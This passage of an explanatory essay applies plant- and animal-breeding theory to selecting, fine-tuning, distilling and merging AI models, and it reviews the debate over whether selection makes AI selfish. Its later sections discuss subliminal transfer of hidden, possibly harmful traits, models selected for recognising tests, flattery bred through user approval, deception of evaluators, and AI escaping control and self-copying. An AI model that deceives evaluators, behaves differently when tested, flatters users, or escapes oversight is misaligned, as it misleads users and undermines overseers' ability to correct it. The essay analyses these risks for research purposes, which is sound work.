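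The model has two main settings. The first, μ, is the standard deviation of the inherited changes divided by that of the noise, so a low μ means noisy measurement. The second, γ, sets the number of parents, K = N^γ, where N is the number of candidates. With 100,000 candidates, a γ of 0.2 keeps 10 parents and a γ of 0.8 keeps 10,000.

Keeping fewer parents speeds up progress only until γ falls to a critical value. Below it, stricter selection slows progress. For very large populations, with changes and noise that both follow the Laplace distribution, Talyigás and colleagues derive

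γc = k/(k + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − kμ))

where k is 1/μ rounded down to a whole number. The table applies their formulas to 100,000 candidates.

| Noise relative to inherited changes | Best number to keep | Progress from keeping only 10, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as large | 7 | 96% |
| 2 times | 46 | 60% |
| 3 times | 316 | 40% |
| 10 times | 12,300 | 24% |

The percentages are rough because the speed of progress approaches its theoretical value very slowly as populations grow. But the simulations with 100,000 candidates also showed an intermediate optimum, and it appeared with normal distributions too.

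With this kind of noise, stricter selection never lowers the expected true value of the selected group in a single round, so the one-round theory still holds. But selection that is too strict reduces gains in later rounds. When the selector keeps very few candidates, only those with exceptional luck survive. The few with the best true values mostly have ordinary luck and are discarded, which removes the descendants that would have produced the later gains. Diversity also falls sharply. When noise is three times as large as the inherited changes and selection is too strict, two random survivors typically share an ancestor only about three generations back.

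The effect vanishes when μ is above 1, that is, when the noise is smaller than the inherited changes. A high score then mostly reflects a high true value, and the selector does best by keeping the same small number of parents however many candidates there are.

Talyigás and colleagues also tried a sexual version, in which each offspring starts from the average of two randomly paired parents. It always advanced more slowly than the asexual version, and it practically stalled when the noise was more than twice as large as the inherited changes. This result doesn't apply to sexual reproduction in general, because the model includes a disadvantage of sex but leaves out a benefit. Averaging pulls the offspring of an exceptional parent back towards the mean, while the random changes are the same size with or without sex. Real crosses between different parents create extra variation, as in the example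 of the two inbred lines. The sexual results also come from computer calculations and have no proof like the one for the asexual model.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 fine-tuned variants of a model in each round. Their true success rates change by about 1 percentage point per round, and a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Then μ is 0.5, γc is 1/3, and the developer should keep about ten variants as parents, not just the top scorer. With more than 2,000 questions, the noise would be smaller than the changes, and the developer could keep only the top scorer.

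This calculation assumes new questions in every round. If the developer reuses questions, the descendants of a variant that scored well by luck will probably score well too, because they tend to give the same answers. The error then accumulates over the rounds. However, the developer can store every rejected variant and test it again later, which the model does not allow.

### Family resemblance among public models

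Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that inherited changes in publicly shared AI models are far from random, contrary to what the breeding model assumes. They collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and used the recorded links between fine-tuned models and their parents to build family trees. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

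Researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and type of task, as its DNA, and measured how similar this text was between related models. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random mutation alone would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If each child differs from its parent by an independent random change with variance s², the expected squared distance is s² between parent and child and 2s² between siblings. If every child also moves by the same amount d in the same direction, the expected squared distance between siblings stays at 2s², but that between parent and child grows to s² + d². Siblings are then closer to each other than to their parent whenever d is larger than the typical random change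 s.

Individual traits also changed fast. Parent and child had different licences in 15% of cases and different types of task in 23%. The licences can be ranked in a single order that fits 84% of the licence changes. Restrictive commercial licences tended to give way to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. Children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

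All of these traits are labels. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model and lists only English may have left its French intact. Siblings may also share labels because the same software filled them in, in which case the direction of change would reflect the upload tools more than the models. The study therefore can't show how quickly abilities change or whether fine-tuned siblings have similar abilities.

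Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, measured something closer to ability. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and they found that its children inherit this. They built 25 small family trees from three base models and seven tasks, and tried to identify each model's parent from these probabilities alone. They knew in advance which tasks the developers could have used, and when they also had the actual training examples, they were right 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a typical tree. The result shows that what a model learns in one round of training can survive the next, although a close fit to training text isn't the same as good work.

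### Fine-tuning as directed change

An equation from the geneticist George Price separates the effect of selection from the effect of whatever happens between parent and offspring. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from it:

change in the mean = Cov(w, z) + average of (z′ − z) among the selected

Here z is a model's value for some trait, z′ is the average value among its descendants, and w is its share of descendants relative to the average model's. The second average gives more weight to models with more descendants.

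In breeding, the second term is close to zero for breeding values, because a parent passes on a random half of its genes, which on average is neither better nor worse than the other half. The breeder can therefore predict the next generation from selection alone. With fine-tuning, the second term can be larger than the first. Suppose a company picks a base model that is 6 points better than average at legal questions, then trains it for customer service, which lowers its legal score by 8 points. The resulting model is 2 points below the average the company started from, despite the 6 points gained by selection.

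Fine-tuning may also shrink the differences between models. If training on the same data removes 60% of every model's distance from a common end point, a base model that led by 6 points before training leads by 2.4 afterwards. The remaining fraction, 0.4, takes the place of heritability in the breeder's equation. A developer can estimate it by fine-tuning several base models in the same way and calculating the slope of their scores after training against their scores before. If the slope is close to zero, the choice of base model hardly matters.

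Dairy breeders have long judged bulls by the milk yields of their daughters. The equivalent for AI is to give each candidate base model a short round of fine-tuning that takes little compute and compare the results. Harris's theory supports this approach because, in it, a lineage's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, which may not be clear from the founder's own score.

In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, and a system's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Since a system can design successors worse than itself, average fitness can fall, even towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself, fitness converges on the highest value the lineage can reach. AI models are easy to copy exactly, which is impossible for a maize plant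 that reproduces by crossing.

Directed change can be very fast. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulated a population after a change in its environment, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaved in the best way. Selection alone took about 145 generations to cut the loss from poor behaviour to 1% of its initial size. When individuals also learned, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation, and passed on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. Trying out one variant of their behaviour before learning reduced this to 6.2 generations, and trying out ten reduced it to 3.9.

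Fine-tuned models pass on what they learned, so they resemble the faster cases. But these cases are fast partly because Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves directly toward the best behaviour. They also prove that when a flawed evaluation directs learning toward the wrong behaviour, individuals settle on that behaviour. Trying more variants only gets them there sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

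Selection on real outcomes can still correct the error, since individuals with the right behaviour leave more descendants, but it works slowly when the error is small. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour is to choose a certain action 60% of the time. Their formula implies that selection eventually needs about 110 generations for each hundredfold cut in the population's remaining loss if the evaluator's target is 50%, and about 450 if it is 55%. A slightly wrong benchmark does less harm per generation than a badly wrong one, but buyers will take much longer to discover the error through experience.

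### Distillation

A developer can also pass on traits through data. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. The two need not be related, and a student can learn from several teachers. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that when lineages share improvements, descent no longer forms a simple branching tree and evolution becomes less Darwinian. Distillation also makes pedigrees less useful, because a record of who fine-tuned which model won't show that a model learned from a rival's outputs.

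Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire traits that its teacher's outputs don't display. They gave a teacher model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, although the data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies could pass on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data.

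The effect largely depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model or very similar ones. A likely reason is that their weights are arranged alike, so imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights as a whole towards the teacher's. If a developer picks a teacher by its mathematics score, the student can therefore inherit unrelated traits too, and reading the training data won't reveal them. Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces this risk.

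### Merging

Merging models is the closest equivalent to crossing plants. A developer combines the weights of two or more models, usually by some form of averaging. The parent models normally have to share a base model, much as parent plants must belong to the same or closely related species. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction, but they excluded merged models from their family analysis and found them much rarer than other descendants.

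Akiba and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models. A search program tried many ways of weighting the parents' layers and kept those that scored best on a set of problems separate from the final test. The merged model solved 52% of the Japanese mathematics problems in that test, while the parents solved 10%, 18% and 30%.

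A breeder's simplest forecast would have been the parents' average, 19%. It fails here because solving these problems takes two abilities. Suppose one model understands 90% of the questions but can do only 20% of the mathematics, and another understands 30% and can do 80%. If the abilities are independent, the models solve 18% and 24% of the problems. A child that inherited each parent's stronger ability would solve 72%. The experiment used small models that are now old, but the same reasoning applies whenever the parents have complementary strengths.

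Plain averaging of model weights removes variation that sexual reproduction would restore. Suppose a developer pairs models at random and averages each pair, and a trait depends additively on the weights. The trait's variance among the merged models is half that among their parents. In a sexual population, the random division of each parent's genes restores the other half. Repeated averaging has no such source of variation, so after five rounds only 1/32 of the variance is left and there is little to select. Merging different layers in different proportions, as Akiba and colleagues did, restores some variation because the same parents can then produce many different models.

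### The argument over the breeding analogy

Some researchers use evolution to predict the goals of AI systems as well as their capabilities. Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems vary, differ in success and pass on their features, and so meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects AI to be selfish.

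Boudry and Friederich reply that domesticated animals meet the same conditions. People bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and often killed the ones that bit. The key factor is who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. Engineers also make large, planned changes, whereas natural selection mostly works with small, unplanned ones.

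AI training is more like dog breeding than natural evolution. A breeder chooses both the dogs' surroundings and the selection criterion, as does a developer who picks the training data and the reward, whereas evolution didn't choose the surroundings in which humans lived. Developers also have finer control than breeders, because training adjusts every weight directly and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. These differences weaken the analogy behind a well-known argument that training can't instil the goals it rewards. According to that argument, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, so a trained AI may likewise ignore what its developers rewarded.

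This is a fair reply to the claim that failure is inevitable, but it is weak evidence of success. Dogs behave well mostly in the kinds of situation their breeders knew about. Nobody has bred a dog more capable than its owner, so we can't tell from dogs whether good behaviour would last at that level of capability. Finer control helps only if the developer rewards the right thing.

Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight and could build AI systems to kill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI for usefulness, and predicts that this will produce flattery rather than a drive for domination. That seems plausible when the proxy score is user approval. A flattering model can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs, so the breeder can end up worse off even though it gets the approval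 it selected for.

One objection is that a clever system could work out what people select for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain where its selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

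Their answer works for deliberate scheming but not for every kind of deception. A developer who picks the release candidate that is better at recognising tests has selected for deceptive behaviour, even if no system planned it. Harris reaches a similar result in theory. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection will favour both deception and ability. Harris suggests tying reproduction to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This removes the human judge, but systems could still exploit the task.

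Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves, competition among them could produce selfishness. They compare such an escape to animals going feral. The selfishness might not appear at first. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the mix of AI types changes only gradually after human control ends, so good behaviour soon afterwards is weak evidence of what selection will eventually sustain.

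For someone choosing a model by its benchmark scores, the breeding analogy is most useful as a reminder that the selector sets the criterion. It doesn't supply any numbers, because those depend on how each new model is derived from earlier ones.

### Which formulas still work

| How the next model arises | What it inherits | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The whole true value | The one-round formula, with the correlation between true values |
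| Fine-tuning by a common method | Part of the parent's advantage, plus a shift shared by all | Advantage × slope of descendants on parents, plus the average shift |
| Distillation | What the teacher's outputs convey, and sometimes hidden traits | None in general; compare students of several teachers |
| Averaging weights | The parents' average, if the trait is additive in the weights | Average of the parents, with half the variance |

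Narrow-sense heritability does not apply to any of these, because it describes what a parent passes on when its genes are randomly divided. The fine-tuning forecast looks similar, but its slope is specific to the training method and has to be remeasured when the method changes.

Forecasts of how several traits will change over several rounds of selection are the hardest to apply to AI systems. Breeders make these forecasts with a matrix of genetic variances and covariances, which they often treat as roughly constant for a few generations. This is reasonable when many genes with small effects underlie the traits and each cross reshuffles the same genes. The covariances between traits across a developer's models depend instead on how the developer chose to vary the models.

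Suppose a developer makes variants of a model by changing two things, the quality of the training answers and the reward for sounding confident. Each unit of quality raises both capability and honesty by 1 point. Each unit of confidence raises capability by 1 point and lowers honesty by 1 point. If the developer varies quality with a standard deviation of 2 and confidence with a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between capability and honesty is 4 − 1 = 3, each trait has a variance of 5, and the correlation is 0.6. If the developer swaps the two standard deviations in the next batch, the correlation is −0.6. Selecting the most capable variant makes the model more honest in the first batch and less honest in the second, although the effects of quality and confidence haven't changed.

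Selection can also reverse a covariance in plants, but it usually has to change gene frequencies over several generations first. A developer can reverse one in an afternoon by changing the training data, and a poor honesty score is a reason to do so. The effects of training may also differ between base models, as they did when Ibrahim and colleagues trained three models to be cold.

Within one batch of models made by one method, the selection index works as it does for maize, but the developer needs to re-estimate the covariances for each new batch. With 50 variants measured on both traits, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. That is small enough for the developer to detect a change of sign, but not a drop from 0.6 to 0.5.
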